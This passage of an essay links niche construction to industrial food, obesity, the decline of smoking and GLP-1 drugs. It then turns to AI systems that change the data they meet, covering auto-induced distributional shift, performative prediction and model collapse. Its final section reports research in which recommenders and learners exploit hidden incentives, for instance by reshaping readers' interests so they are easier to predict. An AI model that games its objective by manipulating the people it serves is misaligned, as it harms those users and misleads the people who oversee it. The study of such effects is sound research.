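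Inactivity can harm health without making people much fatter. Orang Asli who took more steps had lower blood pressure and less diabetes, according to *Physical activity and cardiometabolic health across an extreme lifestyle gradient*. Part of this link may be reverse causation, since illness and excess weight make walking harder. Diet probably explains most of the weight gain, while inactivity adds to the risk of disease.

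### Why a man-made food supply doesn't suit the people who eat it

Industrial food is a difficult case for niche construction theory. People made every part of this environment, so by Laland and Brown's reasoning it should suit them. Amatori describes humans as architects of their own selective landscape and calls chronic diseases "the biological costs of our own ecological success". But by writing "our", Amatori treats the people who build an environment and those who live in it as one group.

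An earthworm has to live in the soil it alters, but a food company can prosper while its customers become ill, provided they keep buying. Suppose a sweeter version of a biscuit sells 20 per cent faster than the original from the same shelf space, and every three months shops divide that space in proportion to sales. The sweeter version will grow from 1 per cent of the shelf to half in just over six years. Nobody has to intend harm, or even know why the biscuit sells. The same process would quickly remove a biscuit that made people sick the same day, but not one that contributed to diabetes 20 years later.

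Some evidence suggests that who owns a food brand affects what it sells. In 2023 Tera Fazzino and colleagues examined American foods from the years when tobacco companies owned several large food brands. Foods from those brands were 80 per cent more likely than others to combine carbohydrates and salt in amounts that encourage overeating. The tobacco companies may have bought brands that already sold such food, so this doesn't prove that they changed the recipes.

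Many people had even less influence over their food than shoppers do. Julien Ayroles, who studies the Turkana, told Live Science that carbohydrates dominate the diet when herders receive food aid or move to cities. In Malaysia, deforestation and government resettlement pushed many Orang Asli away from the forests that had fed them. In Arizona, settlers upstream took much of the river water that the Akimel O'odham, or Pima, needed for farming. The Pima lost their farms and later relied partly on government rations. In 2006, Leslie Schulz and colleagues reported diabetes in 38 per cent of Pima adults in Arizona, compared with 7 per cent of their relatives in a remote part of Mexico.

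The people whose traditional diets were replaced by industrial food did not construct the niche that harmed them. Niche construction theory can describe such cases, but it gives no reason to expect a beneficial result, because that expectation rests on people shaping their environments to suit themselves.

The difference between the people who make food and the people who eat it can't explain everything. People also overeat food they cook for themselves, and companies sell wholemeal bread and frozen vegetables when customers want them. Eaters may also knowingly give up some later health for taste, money and time. In Hall's trial, the ingredients for a week of ultra-processed meals cost about $106 per person, compared with $151 for unprocessed ones. Buying bread instead of baking it also saves hours of work.

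Such a trade can be reasonable. Someone who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year treats an illness 30 years away as less than a quarter as bad as the same illness today. If people understand the risk and accept it, industrial food suits their preferences even though it damages their health.

Price, time and taste may explain why people buy ultra-processed food, but Hall's trial shows that they don't explain why people eat so much of it once it is served. The participants got their food free and already cooked, so eating more saved them neither money nor time. They also rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, yet they ate 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed one.

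### What people gained

Traditional diets often left people hungry. Despite their healthy arteries, the Tsimane had a life expectancy at birth of about 43 years between 1950 and 1989, largely because many children died of infections. The share of the world's young children who are stunted, or too short for their age because of poor nutrition and illness, has fallen from about a third in 2000 to less than a quarter. Iodised salt and fortified flour have prevented many deficiencies, just as niacin prevented pellagra.

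Adults have also become taller. South Korean women born in 1996 are about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier, the largest increase researchers have found in any country. Food is not the only cause, because children who have fewer infections also grow better. *Can Urbanization, Social and Spatial Disparities Help to Understand the Rise*, a study of a city in Burkina Faso, links urban life with better sanitation and health care, and also with rising risks of heart disease and diabetes.

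These gains don't seem to require the whole industrial diet. Cheap grain, clean water and vaccines do most to keep children alive and growing, and a country can have all three without soft drinks. South Korea became rich quickly but kept a diet with many vegetables and fairly little fat. In 2000 Soowon Kim, Soojae Moon and Popkin attributed this partly to a campaign to preserve the traditional diet, in which the government trained thousands of workers to teach Korean cooking.

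## Smoking and obesity: how quickly culture corrects a harmful reward

South Korea tried to preserve a healthy diet before people gave it up. Reversing a harmful pleasure that is already widespread is harder, and smoking is the best-documented case of people doing so. The tobacco plant makes nicotine as a poison against insects, but in the human brain nicotine sets off some of the same signals as food, so smoking is a reward mismatch like the taste for sugar. Several countries have cut smoking to a fraction of its peak, but none has done the same for obesity.

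### Seventy years before the evidence

Workers once rolled cigarettes by hand, at about four a minute. In 1881 James Bonsack patented a machine that made about 200 a minute, and cigarettes became cheap enough to smoke all day. By the late 1940s about four in five British men used tobacco.

The best-known early evidence of the harm came in 1950, from Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain. Both pairs asked hospital patients with lung cancer about their smoking and compared their answers with those of people without the disease. In Doll and Hill's study, two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The odds of having lung cancer were therefore about 14 times as high among smokers as among non-smokers. This difference would have been hard to notice in everyday life, because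 96 per cent of the men without lung cancer smoked too.

In 1965, 42.4 per cent of American adults smoked, the highest rate recorded, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) gives a preliminary figure of 9.1 per cent for 2025. In the UK, the rate fell from 20.2 per cent in 2011 to 9.8 per cent in 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics bulletin *Adult smoking habits in the UK*.

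These figures are self-reported, and more people may deny smoking as it becomes less respectable. But the number of cigarettes sold in the United States also fell, from about 640 billion in 1981 to under 175 billion in 2022, so most of the decline must be real.

According to WHO (2025), the number of tobacco users worldwide fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, although the world's population grew by about two billion. WHO describes the fall of 120 million since 2010 as a 27 per cent drop. The percentage presumably refers to the share of adults who use tobacco, because 120 million is only about 9 per cent of the number of users in 2010.

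### What made people stop

Fortune (2026) lists the usual causes of the decline in American smoking: taxes and price rises, smoking bans, public education and a loss of social acceptability. Many of these changed at the same time, so researchers estimate the effect of each by comparing places or years in which it differed.

People with more schooling seem to have responded first to information about smoking's harms. Damien de Walque reconstructed American smoking histories and found that the most educated quit soonest after the evidence appeared. Doll's long study of British doctors found that lifelong smokers died about ten years early on average. Those who stopped at 50 regained about six of those years, and those who stopped at 30 regained nearly all of them.

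The most reliable estimates concern price. In rich countries, a 10 per cent price rise reduces cigarette sales by about 4 per cent. Roughly half of that reduction comes from fewer people smoking, and the rest from smokers buying less. By this rule, doubling the price would cut sales by about 24 per cent and the number of smokers by about 13 per cent. Smuggling can weaken the effect. *Australian smoking and vaping rates fall yet again* (Chapman, 2026) reports that illegal shops in Australia sell cigarettes at prices last seen in the late 1990s, but that smoking there has continued to fall. Price is therefore unlikely to be the only thing keeping Australians from smoking.

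Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 rich countries and estimated that a complete advertising ban lowers tobacco consumption by roughly 6 per cent. Partial bans did little, probably because companies moved their spending to media that were still allowed. In 2002, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz reviewed 26 studies of smoke-free workplaces and found that the share of workers who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower. A later Cochrane review of national indoor bans found inconsistent effects on smoking rates, so the 3.8-point estimate may be too high.

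Nicotine patches and gum make an attempt to quit about 50% more likely to succeed. Since most unaided attempts fail, this adds only a few successes per hundred.

These effects are too small to account for the whole decline. Together, a doubled price, a complete advertising ban and smoke-free workplaces would lower the American smoking rate only from 42.4 per cent to about 31 per cent. But the estimates mostly describe the first few years after a change. A tax that stops teenagers from starting has more effect each year, as older smokers die and fewer young ones replace them.

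Changed norms probably account for some of the rest, but their effect is the hardest to measure. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler followed a network of 12,067 people for 32 years. When someone's spouse quit, they became 67 per cent less likely to smoke, and when a friend quit, 36 per cent less likely. This looks like the copying that Boyd and colleagues describe, but friends also resemble each other and face the same taxes and bans. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher used similar methods and found that acne, headaches and even height appeared to spread between friends, which suggests that these methods can indicate copying where there is none.

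### Who still smokes

The decline in smoking has been very unequal. ONS's *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (2025) reports that 18.8 per cent of people in routine and manual jobs smoked in 2024, compared with 6.5 per cent of managers and professionals. The rate was 25.5 per cent among people without qualifications and 5.1 per cent among graduates.

If people readily copied successful neighbours, the gap in smoking between richer and poorer people should be closing quickly. Daniel Kotz and Robert West found that poorer smokers in England tried to quit about as often as richer ones but succeeded only about half as often. Poorer smokers had apparently noticed the problem, but stronger addiction, more stress and more friends who smoke could all make it harder for them to quit.

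Some countries started later. UN News (2025) reports that tobacco use among men in South-East Asia, as the WHO defines the region, fell from 70 per cent in 2000 to 37 per cent in 2024, and that the region accounted for more than half of the global decline. Elsewhere in Asia, about half of Chinese men still smoked in 2018, and nearly two-thirds of Indonesian men did in 2021. Few women smoke in either country. The Chinese government, the institution best placed to discourage smoking, owns the country's dominant cigarette maker and depends on it for revenue.

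### Vaping and nicotine pouches

In Great Britain, 9.9 per cent of people aged 16 and over now use e-cigarettes and 8.7 per cent smoke, according to an ONS survey. (The 9.8 per cent figure comes from a different survey, which used a different definition of smokers.) E-cigarettes heat a liquid containing nicotine without burning tobacco, so users avoid most of the toxic substances in smoke.

Peter Hajek and colleagues tested e-cigarettes on 886 smokers who wanted to quit. After a year, 18 per cent of those given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9 per cent of those given nicotine patches, gum or similar products. But 80 per cent of those who quit with e-cigarettes were still vaping, so most were still addicted to nicotine.

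The charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) says in *Fall in smoking means more people now vape than smoke* that vaping has "almost certainly contributed" to the fall in smoking. A WHO official told UN News that e-cigarettes are "fuelling a new wave of nicotine addiction". Both could be right, since about one in five British ex-smokers vaped in 2024, but so did 2.7 per cent of people who had never smoked, or over 900,000 people. Infobae's *Un millón de británicos se sumaron al cigarrillo electrónico* (2026) puts the latest number at about a million. Some of these people might otherwise have taken up smoking. Among people aged 18 to 24, smoking fell from 25.7 per cent in 2011 to 7.2 per cent in 2025, the largest fall of any age group, so vaping has evidently not led most of them to cigarettes.

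Nicotine pouches, which users tuck under the lip, have spread faster than the rules for them. In late 2025 the British health department told the BBC there were no limits on their strength (*Vapers overtake smokers for first time in Britain*). A ban on selling them to under-18s takes effect on 29 October 2026 (Clearing the Air, *UK smoking falls below one in 10*).

Britain has also taxed vaping liquid since 1 October. Tobacco Reporter's *UK Smoking Rate Falls as Vaping Remains More Common* (2026) cites an industry-backed estimate that the tax could lead 946,000 people who vape to switch to smoking only. The industry has an interest in that number, but the risk is real if vaping loses its price advantage. Under a separate law, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later from January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Smoking rate in Britain falls to record low* (2026). The oldest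 of these people will turn 18 that month, so from then on nobody else in Britain will become old enough to buy tobacco legally.

### Obesity since 1980

Doctors usually define obesity as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. Severe obesity means an index of 40 or more. *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults* (Fryar, Afful and Saif, 2026) compiles American surveys in which technicians measured people's height and weight, which are more reliable than surveys that ask people what they weigh.

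| American adults aged 20–74 | With obesity | With severe obesity |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 13.4% | 0.9% |
| 1976–80 | 15.0% | 1.4% |
| 1988–94 | 23.2% | 3.0% |
| 1999–2000 | 30.9% | 5.0% |
| 2017–18 | 42.8% | 9.6% |
| 2021–23 | 40.8% | 10.2% |

The latest fall of 2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 5.4 points either way, so the true change could be a large fall or a modest rise. HealthDay's *Prevalence of Obesity 40.3 Percent in U.S* (2024) reports no significant change in the obesity rate since 2013–14, though severe obesity became more common. *US child, teen obesity rates reach record high* (Kekatos and Premaratne, 2026) reports that obesity among American children is at a record high.

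A Gallup poll suggests a more recent decline in obesity, from 39.9 per cent of American adults in 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025. The poll relies on self-reported heights and weights, and people often understate their weight. The next round of measurements was due to begin in early 2025, with results only after it ends, according to CDC's *NHANES August 2021–August 2023 Data Released with Obesity Report* (2024).

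The largest international study, *Obesity rise plateaus in developed nations and accelerates in developing nations* (Zhou, Phelps and colleagues, 2026), uses measured heights and weights from 232 million people in 200 countries. It found that obesity rose almost everywhere between 1980 and 2024, but that the rise has slowed or stopped in many rich countries. The first slowdown came in Denmark around 1990, according to NDTV's *Obesity Rising Faster In Low And Middle Income Countries*, and adult rates in western Europe have levelled off at between 11 and 23 per cent. Adult rates have reached 30 to 40 per cent in Romania, Czechia and some middle-income countries such as Brazil.

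Childhood obesity may be falling slightly in France, Italy and Portugal, according to Down To Earth's *Obesity among children is rising fastest in low- and middle-income countries*, and laSexta's *Las tasas de obesidad se ralentizan en países de ingresos altos* reports a possible fall among Spanish adults. But in 110 countries, obesity among girls was rising in 2024 at its fastest rate since 1980.

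Rich countries have not levelled off at similar obesity rates, which they should have done if the rise stopped only once everyone biologically prone to obesity had it. New Zealand's rate has also levelled off, but at a high level, according to University of Auckland's *Obesity rates level off in NZ* (2026). How people live must therefore make a large difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest the price and availability of food as causes, but their study tracks obesity rates and can't establish the cause. The European slowdown began too early for new drugs or the recent wave of sugar taxes to explain it.

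### Why food is harder to correct

Several differences between the two problems help to explain why smoking has fallen so much further:

| | Smoking | Overeating |
|---|---|---|
| What people must give up | One product that nobody needs | Parts of a diet, while they go on eating |
| Direct harm to bystanders | Smoke in shared air | Very little |
| Ease of taxing | One product, easy to define | Thousands of products, some of them staples |
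| First signs of trouble | Often none for decades | Weight gain within months, disease years later |
| Industry | Denied the harm and fought regulation | Fought taxes, but can also sell healthier food |

The most important difference is probably that people have to eat. A smoker can throw away the cigarettes and avoid the shop that sells them, but someone who overeats has to decide how much to eat at every meal.

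Strict smoking laws were easier to defend because smoking also harms bystanders. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking Japanese women were more likely to die of lung cancer if their husbands smoked. Campaigners could then argue that indoor bans protected other people, especially workers. Ireland introduced the first national ban covering workplaces, pubs and restaurants in 2004. Laws that restrict what people eat are harder to defend because they protect people from their own choices.

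Earlier warning should, if anything, have made obesity easier to correct than smoking, because people can see themselves gaining weight long before a smoker could detect lung cancer. Many people notice the gain and still cannot reverse it, which suggests that ignorance is no longer the main obstacle.

The tobacco and food industries both tried to create doubt about the harm their products cause. In 1954 American tobacco companies published an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers disputing the evidence on cancer. In the 1960s the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, paid Harvard scientists for a review that played down sugar's part in heart disease, as Cristin Kearns and colleagues showed in 2016 from the group's own letters. Unlike cigarette makers until recently, food companies can change a recipe and keep the customer, which gives them an incentive to make their products less harmful.

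### Sugar taxes, labels and salt

Mexico began taxing sugary drinks in 2014 at about 10 per cent of their price. Arantxa Colchero and colleagues estimated that purchases over the next two years were on average 7.6 per cent lower than they would have been without the tax. A steeper tax in Philadelphia cut sales of taxed drinks in the city by 51 per cent, but some shoppers bought them outside the city instead, which reduced the net fall to 38 per cent.

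The British soft drinks levy works mainly by getting manufacturers to cut sugar. It charges more for drinks with more sugar and nothing for those below a threshold. The government announced it in 2016, two years before it took effect, and companies used the time to change their recipes. The share of drinks above the threshold fell from about half to 15 per cent. David Pell and colleagues estimated that the average household bought about 30 grams less sugar a week in soft drinks, without reducing the volume it bought.

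For a household of 2.4 people, 30 grams a week is only about 7 calories per person per day, compared with the 500 extra that people ate on ultra-processed food in Hall's trial. The reduction was much larger than average for heavy drinkers of sweet drinks. Nina Rogers and colleagues found that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was about 8 per cent lower than expected after the levy. They found no such effect in boys that age, so the result for girls needs confirming.

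In 2016 Chile required black warning labels on foods high in sugar, salt, fat or calories, limited the advertising of these foods to children and removed them from schools. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues estimated that purchases of drinks with warning labels fell by 24 per cent. Total calories bought fell by only about 3.5 per cent, partly because people switched to other products. Because the measures were introduced together, the labels alone may have had a smaller effect.

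Britain's salt programme shows that a craving can weaken when food changes slowly. From 2003, companies gradually reduced the salt in bread and other common foods, and few shoppers noticed. Average intake in England fell from 9.5 to 8.1 grams a day by 2011. Like the niacin that ended pellagra, the change protected people who didn't know about it. Sugar and other sources of calories are harder to remove unnoticed because they also give food much of its bulk and texture.

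### Drugs for an old craving

Laland and Brown made an exception for the taste for salt, fat and sugar. They thought medication might one day deal with it, or that natural selection might favour people who tolerate such food better. The exception is a large one, since about one person in eight worldwide had obesity in 2022, according to the review *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*.

Medication has come closest to what Laland and Brown imagined. GLP-1 drugs imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. They slow stomach emptying and act on the brain to reduce appetite. The first GLP-1 drug, a diabetes treatment, reached patients in 2005, a year before their paper. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss as a weekly injection in 2021 and as a daily pill in December 2025.

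In the main trial of the injection, 1,961 adults received semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks, along with advice on diet and exercise. Those on the drug lost 14.9 per cent of their weight and those on the placebo 2.4 per cent. Tirzepatide, which also imitates a second gut hormone, produced losses of up to 20.9 per cent in a 72-week trial. These losses are much larger than the 1 or 2 per cent in Dicken's diet trial. Nausea and other stomach complaints are common side effects.

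The drugs also prevent some disease. One trial followed 17,604 people who had heart disease and excess weight but not diabetes. Of those taking semaglutide, 6.5 per cent died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 8 per cent of those taking a placebo. About 67 people therefore had to take the drug for an average of nearly three years to prevent one such event.

A smaller experiment suggests that semaglutide changes appetite itself. John Blundell and colleagues gave it to 30 people with obesity for 12 weeks, then served them meals and let them eat as much as they wanted. They ate 24 per cent less than they did after 12 weeks of placebo, and had a weaker preference for fatty food. The drug comes close to fixing the craving, but only while people take it. When volunteers in the main trial stopped, they regained two-thirds of the lost weight within a year. Sam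 West, Susan Jebb and colleagues estimated in a 2026 review that people who stop taking weight-loss drugs return to their starting weight in less than two years.

Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues examined the records of 125,474 Americans who had started a GLP-1 drug and found that 65 per cent of those without diabetes stopped within a year. Side effects, cost and shortages contributed. In a late 2025 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 12 per cent of American adults said they were taking such a drug for weight loss or a chronic condition.

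Price also limits uptake. In November 2025 the American government announced a price of $245 a month for its Medicare programme, far below the list prices of over $1,000. Even at $245, treating every American adult with obesity would cost more than $300 billion a year. Patents on semaglutide began to expire in India, China and some other countries in 2026, and cheaper copies could make treatment affordable to many more people.

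The drugs will improve health faster than they lower obesity rates. Someone who loses 14.9 per cent of their weight drops below the obesity threshold only if their body mass index started below about 35. A person who starts at 42 ends at about 36 and is probably much healthier, but still counts as having obesity.

### Treatment or correction

Whether GLP-1 drugs count as culture correcting a mismatch depends on whether the food environment itself has to change. The drugs are a cultural product, built on decades of shared research, and they spread partly because people see them work for others. In niche construction terms they are counteractive, since they cancel some of the effect of cheap, tempting food. Laland and Brown count spectacles as a solution to short sight, although spectacles do not change books and screens. By that standard, the drugs are a partial solution to the taste for fat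 and sugar.

Spectacles are cheap, though, and few people who need them give them up within a year. The drugs also help people only after they have gained weight. Each new generation of children inherits the same shops and advertisements, and some will need treatment too. Anti-smoking policy changed the environment children inherit. A British child now grows up with fewer smokers to copy, no cigarette advertisements and, from 2027, no legal way to buy cigarettes as an adult.

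If enough people take GLP-1 drugs, the food supply may change too. Sylvia Hristakeva and colleagues tracked American households and found that grocery spending fell by about 5 per cent within six months of someone starting one of the drugs, with the steepest falls in snacks and sweets. Food companies that lose these sales may try harder to sell to everyone else, and they may also develop smaller or lower-calorie products. Nestlé launched a range for users of the drugs in 2024.

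### How quickly

About 70 years passed between Bonsack's machine and Doll and Hill's paper, and another 75 before fewer than one in ten British adults smoked. Together, that is about seven generations of 20 years. The American smoking rate fell by an average of 2.5 per cent a year between 1965 and 2025. The British rate has fallen faster, by about 5 per cent a year since 2011, but at that pace England would reach its target of a 5 per cent smoking rate around 2038 instead of 2030.

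This is extremely quick by genetic standards. A gene with the 1.24 per cent advantage that Scheer and colleagues estimated in the Andes would need about 160 generations, or 3,200 years, to change in frequency as much as American smoking did in 60 years. Selection might hardly act on smoking, because most people killed by it die after they have raised their children.

The cultural response to smoking was slow relative to a human lifetime. An American born in 1920 was 30 when the studies appeared and 84 when the smoking rate had halved. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and that tobacco control prevented another 8 million early deaths.

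Measured obesity rates in the United States have at best levelled off after more than 40 years. If obesity fell from its 2017–18 level as steadily as smoking did, it would return to the 15 per cent of the late 1970s in about 2059.

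## AI systems that change the data they meet

Some AI systems help create the conditions that later shape them, much as people created the food supply that now affects their health. A machine-learning system adjusts to data, such as a record of what people click on. If people act on its output, the next record partly reflects what the system did. A few researchers have compared this with niche construction.

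Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a learning system meets, caused by the system's own outputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, a study of very simple simulated systems. The term excludes changes that would have happened anyway, such as snow changing the data met by a system that learned to predict car crashes from summer data.

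The main example is a news recommender that engineers score by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning more about its readers or by making its readership easier to predict. It might change who the readers are, for instance by showing inflammatory articles that drive moderate people away. It might also change what existing readers want, since people who have seen a false news story even once find it more believable and may be more likely to click on similar stories later.

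Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a system predicts a collision and the warned driver brakes in time to prevent it. A shift can also mislead whoever uses the data next. Krueger and colleagues cite medical records in which people with asthma seemed to be at lower risk from pneumonia, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that gave them less care because of this prediction would remove the treatment that had lowered their risk. The purpose of the three-day rule for cassava in Mozambique was hidden in a similar way, since people who followed it never saw the poisoning it prevented.

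### Hidden and revealed incentives

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the training method wouldn't lead the system to that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience, and revealed otherwise. Two systems scored the same way can therefore behave differently if their training methods differ.

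In their first test, a system guesses two random numbers each round. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the system guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, so a bad guess makes the next round easier.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. An honest system, which always guesses zero, has an average squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. A system that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and, from the second round on, no error on the first. Its total error is higher than the honest system's in the first round and about 1.25 in each later round.

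Ordinary training adjusts each guess in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. On average this pulls the second guess towards zero, and the adjustment doesn't account for the benefit in the next round. Systems trained this way almost never exploited the trick.

Population-based training instead trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It then makes small random changes to settings such as how fast each learner adjusts. If chance pushes one learner's second guess above 0.5, that learner will have a small error in the next round and may be among those copied. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often came to exploit the trick, although the definition of a good score had not changed.

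The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A system that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues designed the system to maximize only the present reward, so it should have defected. Population-based training often produced systems that cooperated instead.

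Copying the best performers was one cause, and Q-learning was another. This common method estimates the average reward of each action from experience, and it led to mostly cooperative behaviour in 10 of 30 runs. The system usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. This happened only when the researchers set particular starting conditions.

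Krueger and colleagues found a remedy they call context swapping for both tests. They gave each learner its own copy of the task and rotated the learners between copies every round, so a learner that made a bad guess left the easier task to the next learner. Rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, except in a population of 10 learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

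### The news simulation

The news simulation had ten kinds of reader and ten kinds of article. Whenever a recommender put an article at the top of the page, the kind of reader who saw it became more interested in its topic. Readers also used the service more if they liked the top article. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time, in 20 trials with copying and 20 without. In the trials with copying, copies of the most accurate recommenders replaced the least accurate ones every ten steps.

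Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too. After a few hundred steps, an audience typically had only one kind of reader.

The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy. At low accuracy, recommenders trained with copying changed their readers less than the others did. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong systems can exploit the incentive. If so, engineers who test a weak version of a system and find no problem can't assume that a stronger version will be safe.

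Rotation did not work in this simulation. The audiences all started out the same but became different as the recommenders changed them. A recommender that had adapted to one audience then had to serve another with different interests. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable here because the best behaviour may differ between audiences.

The simulation is weak evidence about real news services. Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into it and describe it as an extremely crude picture of reality. The results also held only if the starting audience was fairly balanced and the mix of readers could change faster than readers' interests. The experiment shows that selecting for accuracy can increase a shift, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

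### Predictions that move their own target

In performative prediction, the deployed model changes the thing it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out the mathematics in 2020. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank whose model classes an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges the applicant a higher interest rate, which may cause the default. Other predictions can prevent the outcome they predict. If a model identifies a patient as likely to return to hospital, and staff arrange extra care, the patient may not need to return.

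Engineers usually respond to such changes by retraining the model on new data. Suppose a model predicts a single number, θ, and the true average becomes 1 + 0.5θ once people react to the prediction. If the first model predicts 0, the average becomes 1, so the retrained model predicts 1. With further retraining, the predictions become 1.5, then 1.75, and approach 2, where the prediction equals the average.

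The feedback strength, 0.5 in this example, determines what happens:

| Feedback strength | First four predictions | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 | Approaches 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75 | Approaches about 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 | Grows without limit |
| −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75 | Swings ever more widely |

A prediction that retraining would leave unchanged is called a stable point. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, give Perdomo's general condition for retraining to reach one:

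εβ < γ

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change, and γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. For the squared error in the example, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the feedback strength must lie strictly between −1 and 1.

Lynch and Lande's model of adaptive lag has a similar structure, since selection also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each generation. But their optimum moves independently of the population, whereas in performative prediction changes to the predictor move the target. That makes performative prediction closer to Lewontin's revised equation, in which organisms help determine how their environment changes.

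A stable point can have a larger error than another prediction. Suppose the average still follows 1 + 0.5θ, but people also become more alike as the prediction rises, so that the variance is 3 − 0.5θ. Retraining still leads to a prediction of 2, with an average squared error of 2. A prediction of 3 would be half a point too high, because the average would be 2.5, but the variance would fall to 1.5 and the total error to 1.75. A method that searched for the lowest error after people had reacted would choose 3 over 2, even though 3 is too high. In Krueger's terms, the search reveals an incentive that retraining hides.

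A stable point isn't necessarily good for the people involved, either. A bank could settle on a model that sets rates some borrowers can't afford and then correctly predicts their defaults. Fybish and Susnjak describe a more serious case, in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that the patient will probably die. When the patient dies, the records make the model look accurate.

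Changing people also makes it harder for a system to learn about them. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied predictions of which German job seekers would stay unemployed for a long time. Job centres can offer training to those at high risk, and effective training makes the prediction less likely to come true. Using German labour records from 1975 to 2017, they showed that as job centres assign more people to training, the guaranteed upper limit on the model's error in the wider population rises. This limit is for the worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller.

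Feedback also carries errors from earlier rounds of retraining into later ones. If each retraining adds a random error of the same typical size, a feedback strength of 0.5 makes the long-run error about 15 per cent larger than a single round's, and a strength of 0.9 makes it 2.3 times as large. Gao and colleagues found that ordinary confidence intervals, which count only the latest round's error, can miss the stable point far more often than they should.

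### Models trained on the output of models

Language models learn from text, and much new text now comes from other language models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this loop. They trained a language model on human writing, then trained nine more generations, each on text from the one before. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* reports that the last generation produced nonsense almost unrelated to the original text, an effect researchers call model collapse.

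Part of the explanation is familiar from genetics. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that simple models lose rare words as small populations lose rare genes, by chance. If a word has frequency p, the probability that it doesn't appear in a new batch of M words is:

(1 − p)^M

In an experiment with the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, Riis generated 120,000 words or word-like units per generation. A word with a frequency of one in 100,000 has a 30 per cent chance of not appearing in a batch of that size. For a word ten times as common, the chance is about six in a million. If the new batch replaces all the old text, a word missing from it can't return.

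This process does not favour common words over rare ones. In this respect it resembles genetic drift, which biologists distinguish from selection. Selection occurs when people or programs decide what to publish. In Riis's equations, the text becomes shallower if publication only reflects what is already typical, but it can keep a richer structure if publishers reward quality, correctness or novelty. His models process only a few words at a time, and he does not claim that modern language models work like this.

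Learners can also distort text in a consistent direction. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares model collapse with how human languages change as they pass through a chain of learners who each add to the same biases. Even weak biases can add up, as the earlier calculation about memorable falsehoods showed. Larger batches of text would make rare words less likely to disappear by chance, but they would not remove a shared bias.

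Real developers rarely discard all human writing, so Shumailov's experiment exaggerates the danger. Still, *How to Synthesize Text Data Without Model Collapse?* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models performed worse when a larger share of their initial training data was synthetic.

Most models also learn from the output of many others. Xie, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Data Pollination*, their name for the unintentional spread of model output through websites and training data. In experiments with 320 language models, they found that diversity among models could protect a mixed population from much of the collapse seen when a single line of models learns only from itself. The mixed population's performance could stay stable or even improve.

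Training on each other's outputs may also reduce that diversity. Vu et al. (2026) found in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?* that models could learn concepts missing from their original data, but could also become more alike on shared tasks. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compared 105 language models, concludes that consulting three AI assistants is nearly the same as consulting one of them three times. If mixing protects models only while they differ, its benefit could shrink as they learn from one another.

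The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used this loop deliberately. *The One-Word Census* reports that it trained a chat model on the outputs of a related reasoning model. A later DeepSeek model also had synthetic text in its training history, yet its answers were among the most distinctive of those tested. How developers select and combine synthetic text therefore seems to matter, as well as how much they use.

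### People as part of the loop

Model output can also reach later models through people. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,000 hours of recorded speech from before and after ChatGPT's release. People had begun to use more of the words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous", according to *Role Reversals* in Communications of the ACM. The pattern suggests that people copy chatbots as they copy one another, though vocabulary also changes for other reasons.

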